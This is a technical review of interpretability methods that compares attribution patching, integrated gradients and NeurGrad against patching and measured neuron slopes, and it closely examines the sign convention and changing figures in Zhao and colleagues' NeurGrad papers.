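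A circuit can also contain nearly all the right components and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) looked for the smallest circuit from attribution patching that included at least 90% of the components in a circuit researchers had found by hand. Its faithfulness was 0% on the task of choosing the right name and 51% on a task about comparing numbers. The paper suggests that a similar failure on a grammar task came from a single missing connection, between the input and the first feed-forward block.

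Comparisons are fair only between sets of the same size. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a test of prompt tokens broke this rule. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method with larger scores keeps more of the prompt and can seem more faithful without ranking the tokens any better. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes every method keep the same expected share of tokens.

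### Averaging over circuit sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoid choosing one circuit size by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, their two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

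The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. If every circuit has a faithfulness of 1, CPR is about 1 and CMD is 0. If every circuit up to half the model has a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR rises to about 1.37, but CMD worsens to about 0.37. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, different teams achieved the strongest results on the two scores (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

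Large circuits make up most of both areas. Circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of each area, and those with under 1% of the connections account for less than 1%. A method that recovers nothing until the circuit includes the whole model gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, and random circuits in the benchmark have similar CMDs, between 0.68 and 0.75. A method whose circuits are useless up to 5% of the connections and perfect from 10% upwards gets a CMD of only 0.07.

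Mueller and colleagues designed CMD to favour methods that find every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt the answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can instead favour methods that miss some of these components. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the metric, another subtracts 4, and 30 others add 0.1 each, so the total is 4. A correct ranking by absolute size puts the first two neurons at the top, and a circuit of those two has a faithfulness of 0.25. An estimator that misses the harmful neuron would choose the first neuron and a minor one. That circuit has a faithfulness of about 1.28, which is much closer to 1.

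The two areas may also come from different circuits. In the version of the test that Zhang and Wang ran, the circuits for CPR contain the components with the highest signed scores, and those for CMD contain the components with the highest absolute scores. This is why one method can have a CPR above 3 and a CMD near 0.05 on the same task. If both areas came from the same circuits, CMD could not be less than the distance between CPR and 1.

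These set-level scores don't directly test whether an estimator gets individual effects right. Mueller and colleagues included exact activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection separately. On the name task, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where ordinary attribution patching had 0.15. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it takes more compute, and this may explain part of the difference. They also note that effects measured separately may not predict what happens when many connections are ablated together.

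The benchmark's scores also need careful interpretation because they depend on whether a method selects single neurons or whole components. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, including the output of a feed-forward block. They count one of a block's $d$ coordinates as $1/d$ of all the connections leaving the block. Selecting a whole block counts as selecting all of those connections, so methods that select whole components do poorly at small sizes even if their effect estimates are good.

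### What counts as the true value

Every score so far takes a measurement as the truth, and the measurement depends on how researchers intervene. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
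- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Researchers who reviewed seven earlier studies found that no two made all the same methodological choices. They also found that small changes in method often altered a circuit's faithfulness substantially, and they concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, Mueller and colleagues point out that if the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the circuit prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it produces the right name.

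The replacement value affects how accurate the same estimator appears. In Zhang and Wang's tests on the name task, attribution patching in GPT-2 had a median error of 13.2% with zero as the replacement and 4.9% with a value from another prompt. In Pythia-410M the order was reversed, with 9.4% for zero and 13.3% for another prompt. Besides zero and the mean, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Mueller and colleagues found that estimates based on contrasting prompts did better than those based on means or optimal constants, but they expected this because their test also ablates with contrasting prompts.

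Changing the output metric has a similar effect. Using pre-nonlinearity values for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report errors of 33% for the raw logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for log probability, although the confidence intervals overlap. The direction of patching can also matter. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved method, AtP*, ranked attention components noticeably worse when they measured effects by restoring information instead of destroying it. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

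Scoring also requires choosing how to average effects over prompts. Kramár and colleagues define a neuron's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but their estimate averages the absolute values of the per-prompt estimates. A neuron that helps on some prompts and hurts equally on others therefore has a true contribution of 0, but would get a positive score even if the estimate for each prompt were perfect. Kramár and colleagues also note that a neuron that responds to only one name has a small average effect, even if it is essential on prompts with that name.

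The measured slope depends on how far researchers shift the activation. The neuron from the earlier example, with an activation of 3 and a probability of $\sigma(4a-2)$, has a local slope of 0.00018. If researchers shift the activation by up to 2 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and fit a line as Zhao and colleagues do, the slope is 0.013, because the largest downward shifts reach the steep part of the curve. Compared with this fitted slope, the plain gradient is too small by a factor of more than 70, even though it gives the local slope exactly.

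## Which estimate is closer to a neuron's measured slope?

In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2025, Zhao and colleagues measured the slopes of randomly chosen neurons and compared them with the plain gradient, integrated gradients (IG) and two other estimates. IG beat the plain gradient in every model where they ran both, and their own method, NeurGrad, had the highest correlation with the measured slopes in all seven models. The plain gradient did badly because its signs disagreed with the measurements, though its sizes were about right. A correctly computed derivative cannot have the wrong sign for a small shift, so the ranking depends on what the researchers measured.

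### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues used two BERT models and five models that predict the next token. The prompts came from MyriadLAMA, a dataset that phrases each fact in several ways so that results don't depend on one wording. For each model, they sampled 1,000 prompts (200 for Llama2-70B) that it answered correctly with a single token, and 100 random neurons per prompt. Because the prompts differ from model to model, the results are safer to compare within a model than between models.

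The window of ±2 came from a pilot with 10 prompts and 1,000 neurons per prompt. The answer's probability changed almost in proportion to the shift even over ±10, but the fit was better over narrower windows. For BERT, ±2 is still a very large shift. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024), an earlier technical report, gives the typical range of activations on a prompt as −0.17 to 4.83 in BERT-base, with a mean of −0.04, and −21.6 to 7.13 in Llama2-7B, with a mean of 0. BERT's nonlinearity, GELU, never outputs less than about −0.17, so nearly all the downward shifts set a typical BERT neuron to a value it could never reach by itself.

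NeurGrad multiplies the plain gradient by the sign of the activation:

$$\mathrm{NeurGrad}_i = \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,S_i$$

It leaves the gradient unchanged when the activation is positive and flips its sign when the activation is negative. The remaining method, log-probability increase, comes from Yu and Ananiadou (2024) and scores a neuron by how much it increases the log probability of the answer. Their code supports only Llama 2 models, and both it and IG needed too much memory to run on the 70B version.

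These are the shares of near-linear neurons and the correlations between estimated and measured slopes:

| Model | Near-linear neurons | Plain gradient | IG | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.0% | −0.891 | 0.736 | 0.9998 |
| BERT-large | 92.1% | −0.931 | 0.717 | 0.996 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 94.8% | −0.128 | 0.585 | 0.809 |
| Llama2-7B | 96.6% | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 0.104 | 0.294 | 0.586 |
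| Llama3.1-8B | 95.4% | 0.007 | 0.510 | 0.729 |
| Llama2-70B | 92.1% | 0.028 | – | 1.000 |

On Llama2-7B, log-probability increase had a correlation of 0.647, higher than IG's and lower than NeurGrad's. Qwen2.5-7B has by far the fewest near-linear neurons and also the lowest correlations for IG and NeurGrad, as one would expect if a single slope describes its neurons poorly.

IG was also much slower. On Llama2-7B, it took 19.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 for log-probability increase, 0.16 for NeurGrad and 0.15 for the plain gradient. The gap between IG and the plain gradient depends on the model. *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合*, a Japanese-language conference paper by the same three researchers from March 2025, reports that IG took 26 times as long as the gradient in BERT-base and 134 times as long in Llama2-7B. The paper explains that IG has to change the activations one feed-forward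 layer at a time. The IG scores in this comparison are therefore probably each neuron's share of a whole layer's effect, not the exact effect of removing that neuron, which would require a separate path for each neuron.

### Correlation and error disagree

The mean absolute errors rank the methods differently. They are in units of probability per unit of activation:

| Model | Plain gradient | IG | NeurGrad |
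|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BERT-large | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama3.2-3B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama2-7B | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama2-70B | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

On Llama3.1-8B, IG's error is about half of NeurGrad's, although NeurGrad has the higher correlation (0.73 against 0.51). IG also has a slightly lower error on Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These lower errors don't show that IG estimates slopes better, because an estimator can get a low error by returning numbers close to zero.

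The 2024 report allows a rough check of this. Its absolute gradients sum to 129.7 over all neurons in BERT-base and 214.4 in BERT-large, an average of 0.0035 and 0.0022 per neuron. If the measured slopes are about the same size, an estimator that always returns zero would have errors equal to those averages. IG's errors are 0.0030 and 0.0021, so by this measure it is barely more accurate than always returning zero in either model. NeurGrad's error in BERT-base is less than a hundredth of the typical slope.

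For Llama2-7B, the sum is 0.36, which averages 1.0 millionth over the model's 352,256 neurons, or 1.8 millionths over the smaller neuron count that Zhao and colleagues list next to the sum. The errors of IG and NeurGrad, 1.2 and 1.3 millionths, lie in the same range. Neither method is clearly more accurate than an estimate of zero for every neuron, and their difference of 0.1 millionths means very little.

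IG's scores are probably close to zero because of the unit problem described earlier. Most BERT activations lie between −0.17 and 0, so with a baseline of zero, an unconverted IG score is less than a fifth of the slope. On Llama3.1-8B, most likely IG's scores are again too small, while NeurGrad's follow the pattern of the slopes better but are the wrong size. Multiplying NeurGrad's scores by a constant could correct some of their error.

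### Using the scores to raise the answer's probability

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether each method finds neurons that can raise the answer's probability. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took each method's top 1, 4 or 16 neurons and shifted their activations by 0.1 to 1, up if the neuron's score was positive and down if it was negative. The neurons selected with NeurGrad raised the probability the most on Llama2-7B and on both BERT models.

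Part of this advantage comes from how the methods select neurons. The rankings by IG and log-probability increase included only neurons with positive scores, although about half of all neurons have negative slopes. A researcher could also pick the neurons with the most negative IG scores and shift them downwards. The test also moves every neuron by the same amount, which suits a method that ranks neurons by slope. A neuron with a steep slope and an activation near zero is an excellent choice for this test, but IG gives it a score near zero.

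In the experiment with up to 4,096 random neurons described earlier, the researchers shifted each neuron in the direction NeurGrad predicted would help. The changes were more predictable in BERT-base than in Llama2-7B, and BERT-base's correlation between predicted and actual changes stayed above 0.8 for shifts of up to 2. In Llama2-7B, the probability moved noticeably only when more than about 1,000 neurons changed together.

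These correlations do not show that the predictions were the right size. For BERT-base, the linear prediction is that shifting 4,096 neurons with an average slope of 0.0035 by 0.5 each raises the probability by about 7.2. The largest possible rise is less than 1, so the prediction is too high by a factor of at least seven. The correlation can still be high because the researchers seem to compute it separately for each prompt and set of neurons, over shifts in steps of 0.01, and then average the results. Within one set, the predicted change is the shift times a constant, so the correlation tests only whether the probability changes fairly steadily in the predicted direction.

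Slopes are also spread widely over the network. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues sorted neurons by the size of their slopes and added them up, and the total kept growing until they had included nearly all the neurons. In BERT the slopes get larger with depth. In Llama 2 they peak in the middle layers, decline, and rise again at the end. The researchers took the smooth growth of the total as evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons determines whether a model can state a fact. It shows that many neurons can slightly change the answer, but the current answer doesn't necessarily depend on every neuron with a usable slope.

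### Slopes as clues to the right answer

NeurGrad scores can also serve as features for a classifier. Zhao and colleagues built MCEval8K, a collection of 22 multiple-choice tasks with up to 8,000 questions each. They computed each neuron's NeurGrad score for every candidate answer, then had the neurons vote for the answer whose scores best matched the pattern of correct answers in the training questions. On Llama2-7B with worked examples in the prompt, they report an average accuracy of 62% for votes based on the sign of the score and 64% for votes based on its size. Choosing the answer the model rated most probable was right 51% of the time, and random guessing would be right 32% of the time. Unlike that baseline, the voting methods had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled questions.

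Activations were sometimes better features than gradients. On Llama2-7B, votes based on activations classified 85% of news articles correctly, compared with 70% for votes based on gradients. Gradients were slightly better on commonsense questions (64% vs. 61%) and on facts in five languages (64% vs. 62%).

Two of the observations from these tests have simpler explanations than the ones Zhao and colleagues give. On a task with the answers "yes" and "no", 97% of neurons had scores of opposite sign for the two answers. This is expected if "yes" and "no" share nearly all of the probability, because anything that raises one must then lower the other. They read it as a sign of strong polarity. Scores were also 5.4 times as large when the prompt contained worked examples. The gradient of a probability is proportional to that probability, and worked examples probably make the model much more likely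 to answer in the expected format. They suggest instead that the examples activate the relevant neurons. Repeating the measurement with log probability would distinguish between these explanations.

### The sign puzzle

Zhao and colleagues designed NeurGrad after noticing that gradients matched the measured slopes in size but not in sign. They report an average correlation of 0.961 between the absolute values of the gradients and the measured slopes, and −0.429 between the signed values. The −0.429 does not match their table, where the plain gradient's seven correlations average −0.215. The correlations for the six models in the Japanese paper, three BERTs and three Llama 2s, average −0.431, so the −0.429 may be left over from an earlier set of models.

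Either way, the result is strange. For a small shift $\delta$,

$$P(a_i+\delta) - P(a_i) \approx S_i\,\delta$$

whether $a_i$ is positive or negative. If an activation of −0.10 has a gradient of 0.02, moving it to −0.09 raises the probability by 0.0002. The sign of the activation has no role in this. Zhao and colleagues explain the near-linear response with the same first-order expansion, and even define the empirical gradient in it as the partial derivative. With more than 90% of BERT's neurons close to linear, the correlation between gradients and measured slopes should be close to 1. They found −0.89 and −0.93.

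One hypothesis is that the experiment shifted the magnitude of each activation instead of its value. Suppose the program added $\delta$ to a positive activation but subtracted it from a negative one, so that a positive shift always made the neuron's output larger in absolute terms. As long as the sign stays fixed, $a_i = \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,|a_i|$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dP}{d|a_i|} = \frac{dP}{da_i}\cdot\frac{da_i}{d|a_i|} = \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\frac{dP}{da_i}$$

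This is the formula for NeurGrad. In the example, the program would move the activation from −0.10 to −0.11, the probability would fall by 0.0002, and the researchers would record a slope of −0.02. This procedure is a guess, because the paper describes the intervention only as shifting activations, but it explains much of the table.

In BERT, activations cannot fall below about −0.17 but can reach at least 4.83, and their mean is −0.04, so most are probably small and negative. Negative activations reverse the sign, and doing this for most neurons gives a strongly negative correlation with the gradient. In the gated blocks of Llama and Qwen models, positive and negative activations are both common, so about half the signs change and the correlation should be near zero. It is between −0.13 and 0.10 in four of these five models, but 0.30 in Llama2-7B.

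The hypothesis can be made more exact. Suppose the measured slope $g_i$ is proportional to $\operatorname{sign}(a_i)S_i$, plus noise that has nothing to do with the gradients. Slopes average roughly zero over all neurons, as Zhao and colleagues report, and if the same is true of the gradients, then

$$\frac{r(S,g)}{r(\mathrm{NeurGrad},g)} = \frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,S_i^2}{\sum_i S_i^2}$$

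The right-hand side is the share of the total squared gradient that belongs to neurons with positive activations, minus the share that belongs to neurons with negative ones. The noise cancels out of the ratio. The published correlations then imply these shares:

| Model | Share of squared gradient at positive activations |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 5% |
| BERT-large | 3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42% |
| Llama2-7B | 69% |
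| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50% |
| Llama2-70B | 51% |

Anyone with the models could compute the same shares from one forward and one backward pass per prompt, without any intervention. A share near 50% for Llama2-7B would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for that model.

The errors are also consistent with the plain gradient having the right size but the wrong sign, which would put it off by twice the size of the slope. Twice the average gradient is 0.0070 in BERT-base and 0.0044 in BERT-large, and the plain gradient's errors are 0.0061 and 0.0046.

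IG offers further support. When the response is linear and only one neuron moves,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i S_i = |a_i|\cdot\mathrm{NeurGrad}_i$$

so IG has the same sign as NeurGrad. If BERT's measured slopes were ordinary slopes, IG would have the wrong sign for every neuron with a negative activation and should correlate negatively with them. It correlates at 0.74 and 0.72. This also suggests why IG trails NeurGrad. The factor $|a_i|$ varies from neuron to neuron, and that alone lowers the correlation. If activations followed a bell curve centred on zero and were unrelated to the slopes, the correlation would be 0.80 even with perfect gradients. Dividing IG by $|a_i|$ would remove the factor, and IG might then do about as well as NeurGrad.

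### What the hypothesis leaves unexplained

If a shift in magnitude fully explained the results, NeurGrad should do well in every model, but its correlation is only 0.59 to 0.81 in the four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Random noise could cause these low correlations, but it would also weaken the match between the sizes, and Zhao and colleagues report averages of 0.961 for sizes and 0.848 for NeurGrad. Either NeurGrad gives the wrong sign to some neurons with large slopes, or the 0.961, like the −0.429, comes from a different set of models.

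Rounding error is a plausible source of noise in the larger models. With a slope of one millionth, a shift of 2 changes the probability by two millionths. Between 0.5 and 1, 16-bit half precision can represent numbers only in steps of about 0.0005, and 32-bit single precision in steps of about 0.00000006. In half precision, most of these changes would disappear or consist entirely of rounding error, and even in single precision, small errors from every layer add up. Zhao and colleagues also suspected noise in 2024. For random neurons in Llama 2, the response looked more linear over wider windows, whereas in BERT it looked less linear, and they suggested that the additional data points averaged out the noise. Larger shifts would also stand out more from the noise. Their counts of positive and negative neurons in Llama2-7B add up to only 92%, which suggests that the measured slope of the other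 8% was exactly zero.

But rounding cannot explain BERT's correlation of −0.9. A shift of 2 in BERT changes the probability by about 0.007 on average, far more than the rounding error in single precision. Random errors would also pull the correlation towards zero, and multiplying the gradients by the signs of the activations would not remove them.

The same reasoning rules out some ordinary programming mistakes. Differentiating the loss instead of the probability would reverse every gradient and give a correlation near −1 in all models, which does not fit the Llama result. Computing the gradient at one point in a gated block and shifting the activation at another could scramble the signs in Llama and Qwen, but it would not explain the BERT result, because BERT has no gates. Scaling activations instead of shifting them would give slopes of $a_i S_i$, whose sizes would not match those of the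 gradients. Whatever produced the table's results must preserve the size of the slope and reverse its sign when the activation is negative.

The reported figures for Llama2-70B are hard to reconcile. For each neuron, NeurGrad and the plain gradient have the same magnitude, so their errors can differ by at most twice the average gradient magnitude. The reported errors of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ therefore require an average of at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, but the sum in the 2024 report implies an average below 10⁻⁶ for this model. A few extremely large gradients in the sample could explain both this discrepancy and the correlation of 1.000, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence about ordinary neurons. If the sample has no such gradients, one of the reported figures is wrong.

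### Three versions of the results

The formula for NeurGrad changed sign between publications. The 2024 report and the Japanese paper both have

$$\bar G_i = -\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,S_i$$

while the ACL paper has no minus sign. All three report strong positive correlations for NeurGrad, which is impossible if the symbols mean the same thing each time. The version with the minus sign also contradicts the BERT results printed next to it. Most of BERT's activations are negative, so that formula returns the plain gradient for most neurons, and the plain gradient had a correlation of about −0.9. The ACL version is the one that fits the tables.

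The numbers for Llama 2 changed as well:

| | 2024 report | March 2025 | ACL, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama2-7B, IG | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama2-7B, NeurGrad | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama2-70B, plain gradient | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama2-70B, NeurGrad | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of the three publications explains the changes. A change in numerical precision could have caused them, and so could a new random sample if a few neurons with large slopes dominate the correlation. IG ranks above the plain gradient and below NeurGrad in every version that includes it, so the order is more reliable than the values.

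The papers also contain smaller errors. Compared with 2024, the ACL table swaps the IG and NeurGrad correlations between BERT-base and BERT-large but leaves the plain gradient's correlations unchanged. In the Japanese paper, an appendix column labelled as the share of linear neurons exactly repeats NeurGrad's correlations and disagrees with the shares in the main text. These errors don't change the ranking of the methods, but they make it more plausible that the sign convention was misdescribed.

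### How to settle it

The simplest way to find out how the activations were shifted is to read the code in xzhao-tkl/NEG, the public repository that Zhao and colleagues name. The line that writes the shifted activation back into the model adds either $\delta$ or $\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\delta$ to the activation. The experiment that raised the top neurons can't show which, because it also shifted activations and may well have used the same code.

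The other way is to remeasure some slopes with a finite difference. The same puzzle came up in *About the sign of gradients from token probability w.r.t. intermediate activations*, a PyTorch forum thread. A user computed the gradient of a token's probability in a Llama-style model, then changed activations by hand and found that the effect seemed to depend on the activation's sign. K. Frank replied that the sign has no special role and that PyTorch's gradients should match the measured changes apart from rounding error.

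Frank recommends changing the activation by half a step in each direction:

$$S_i \approx \frac{P(a_i+\varepsilon/2) - P(a_i-\varepsilon/2)}{\varepsilon}$$

Shifting the activation in both directions cancels the error from the second derivative, which remains if it is shifted in only one. For the invented neuron with $P(a)=\sigma(4a-2)$, the exact slope at an activation of 0.7 is 0.856. With a step of 0.1, the two-sided formula gives 0.854, while shifting only upwards gives 0.786. The researcher then repeats the measurement with smaller and smaller steps. The estimate should settle on the true slope, then become erratic once the change in probability is no larger than the rounding error. Frank therefore advises double precision, which uses 64 bits per number.

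BERT-base would be the best model for this check. It is small, its average gradient is roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times as large as Llama2-7B's, and its signs disagree almost as strongly as BERT-large's. Testing fifty neurons with positive activations and fifty with negative ones, at four step sizes, would take only 800 altered runs. The neurons should have large gradients so that rounding errors don't change the sign. If the hypothesis of a shift in magnitude is correct, the two-sided formula will match the plain gradient for both groups, and subtracting the step from negative activations instead of adding it will reproduce the published pattern.

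If the formula failed to match the gradient for neurons with negative activations, the error would be in the gradient computation. Such an error would not make NeurGrad a better estimate of the ordinary slope. A correct gradient equals the slope for small shifts by definition, and it must also be close to the fitted slope where the response is nearly linear over the whole window. So the plain gradient should be the better estimate of how the output responds to a small change in an activation, even though it came last in the published table.

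NeurGrad's sign shows whether the answer becomes more probable when a neuron's activation moves further from zero, rather than when it increases. For the neuron with an activation of −0.10 and a gradient of 0.02, the plain gradient is positive because adding to the activation raises the probability. NeurGrad is negative because making the activation more negative lowers it. Either number can be used to steer the model, provided that the program shifts activations in the direction that number is defined for. With the wrong convention, the shift would move the probability the wrong way for every neuron with a negative activation, which is most neurons in BERT.

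## Which estimate finds the neurons that matter when removed or replaced?

Researchers have tested gradients and IG against ablation and patching mostly on attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks and the connections between them, which are all larger than a neuron. IG usually finds better circuits than the plain gradient, but its advantage varies by task, and averaging just two gradients gives most of that advantage. Studies that silence individual neurons tend to use gradient times activation without also testing IG.

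### Integrated gradients for circuits

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced IG-inputs in March 2024, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, as a way to choose the connections in a circuit. A connection carries the output of one component, $u$, into the input of a later one, $v$, and patching it changes only what $v$ receives from $u$. If $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and contrasting prompts, and $g_v$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$, the estimated effect is

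$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot g_v$$

Attribution patching computes $g_v$ on the original prompt. In this study, IG-inputs averages $g_v$ over five blends of the two prompts' token vectors. In GPT-2 small, $z_u$ has 768 coordinates, so patching a connection is usually a much bigger change than patching one neuron, which makes its effect harder to estimate linearly.

Hanna and colleagues scored all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on six tasks, using both estimates and exact patching. They built circuits of up to 1,000 connections from each set of scores, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit worked. They then replaced the activations on all other connections with those from the contrasting prompt and measured faithfulness:

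| Task | Metric | Plain gradient and IG | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Logit difference | Both level off near 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Pronoun for a profession | Logit difference | Both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 connections |
| Country for a capital | Logit difference | IG ahead by at least 0.2 | No clear lead |
| Year later than a given year | Probability difference | IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear lead |
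| Verb that agrees with its subject | Probability difference | IG far ahead; gradient useless below 1,000 connections | Avoids the gradient's failure |
| Category of a word | Probability difference | IG far ahead | Below the best IG circuit |

IG was clearly ahead on all three tasks that used a probability difference, but on only one of the three that used a logit difference. This fits the earlier point that the linear estimate works better for logits. Saturation of the output probability is probably not the main reason for IG's lead, because that lead was large on the verb and category tasks, where the full model's probability difference was only 0.16 and 0.21, and small on the year task, where it was 0.81.

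The gradient failed on the verb task partly because of how Hanna and colleagues built circuits. They deleted any component that had no incoming connections left, and at 100 and 200 connections this deleted the gradient's entire circuit. A ranking of individual neurons doesn't have this problem, although it can still miss an essential neuron.

IG can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric. The plain gradient of this divergence is always zero. IG with this metric found the best circuit for the category task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that later tests often judge circuits by the same divergence, so a circuit chosen this way has an advantage that doesn't come from integration.

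### Agreement with exact patching

*Beyond Patching* repeats the usual explanation for IG's advantage, which is saturation at the original prompt. If saturation were common, IG should have much smaller errors than the plain gradient. Hanna and colleagues found that IG's errors were generally smaller, but not consistently, and that the difference was tiny compared with the errors.

IG did better on the largest effects. Its Pearson correlation with the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and the plain gradient's was always lower. The plain gradient had the higher Kendall correlation, which depends mostly on unimportant connections. IG's top-ranked connections overlapped more with those from exact patching than the plain gradient's did, but only among roughly the top 50, or 0.15% of all connections. So saturation may affect a few important connections without changing the average error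 much.

Hanna and colleagues tried between two and 50 steps for IG-inputs on three tasks and found that three were enough, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 for an accurate integral. Hanna's team suggests that the two prompts' activations may be close together, unlike an image and a black baseline, or that finding good circuits may not require an accurate integral.

An even simpler method did almost as well. It averages only the gradient on the original prompt and the gradient on the contrasting prompt:

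$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g_v^{\text{original}} + g_v^{\text{contrasting}}\big)$$

Five-step IG beat this average on only one of the six tasks, the verb task. Two-step IG did worse than this average because it uses the gradients at the original prompt and the halfway blend, but not at the contrasting prompt.

For the earlier neuron with $P(a)=\sigma(4a-2)$, moving the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.88, but gradient times activation predicts almost no change. Two-step IG predicts a fall of 0.11, and averaging the gradients at the two ends predicts 0.63. Averaging also fails when the curve is flat at both ends. For a move from 3 to −2, it predicts a fall of 0.0009, when the true fall is almost 1.

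Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task and no exact patching. Integrated gradients did better wherever the methods differed. There were no complete failures like the one on the verb task, but the researchers didn't test very small circuits in these models.

### Sparse features and early layers

In the same month, Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) applied IG to activations inside the model instead of to the prompt. They studied Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and most of their units were features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features.

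On 30 prompts that required a verb to agree with a subject several words earlier, attribution patching generally estimated the exact patching effects accurately, but it underestimated some effects in the first feed-forward block and in the residual stream of the early layers. IG with ten steps was much more accurate there. In GPT-2 small, the connection that the plain gradient wrongly left out of the verb circuit also led into the first feed-forward block. One likely reason is that a change this early passes through nearly all the model's nonlinear operations before it reaches the output.

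Marks and colleagues then used IG for all their circuits, so they did not test whether the plain gradient would have found worse ones. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 up (counting from zero), because components in earlier layers often respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. Their circuit scores therefore exclude the first feed-forward block, where IG had improved the estimates.

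They also built circuits from coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, which they call neurons. It took about 1,500 of these coordinates to recover half of the model's performance, whereas fewer than 100 features and error terms recovered most of it. Arora and colleagues ran a similar test with IG on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of feed-forward neurons, read before the down-projection, were about a hundredth the size of circuits made of feed-forward output coordinates, and the ratio was similar in Gemma-2 2B. The choice of unit can therefore greatly change the size of a circuit even when the estimator stays the same.

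Arora and colleagues compared IG with RelP in this test but did not include the plain gradient. RelP needs only one modified backward pass and, according to *RelP* (2025), finds feature circuits about as faithful as IG's.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues covers more models and harder tasks. Besides choosing the right name, it includes arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge set. IG uses five steps, and all the methods compared here use contrasting prompts.

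The main comparison scores connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. A separate one scores single coordinates of these components' outputs. Neither scores the neurons inside feed-forward blocks. The table gives the average CMD over each model's tasks, and lower CMD is better. Arora and colleagues published the averages for Llama 3.1, and the others are averages of Mueller and colleagues' scores for each task.

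| Model | Tasks | Gradient, connections | IG-inputs, connections | IG-activations, connections | Gradient, coordinates | IG, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

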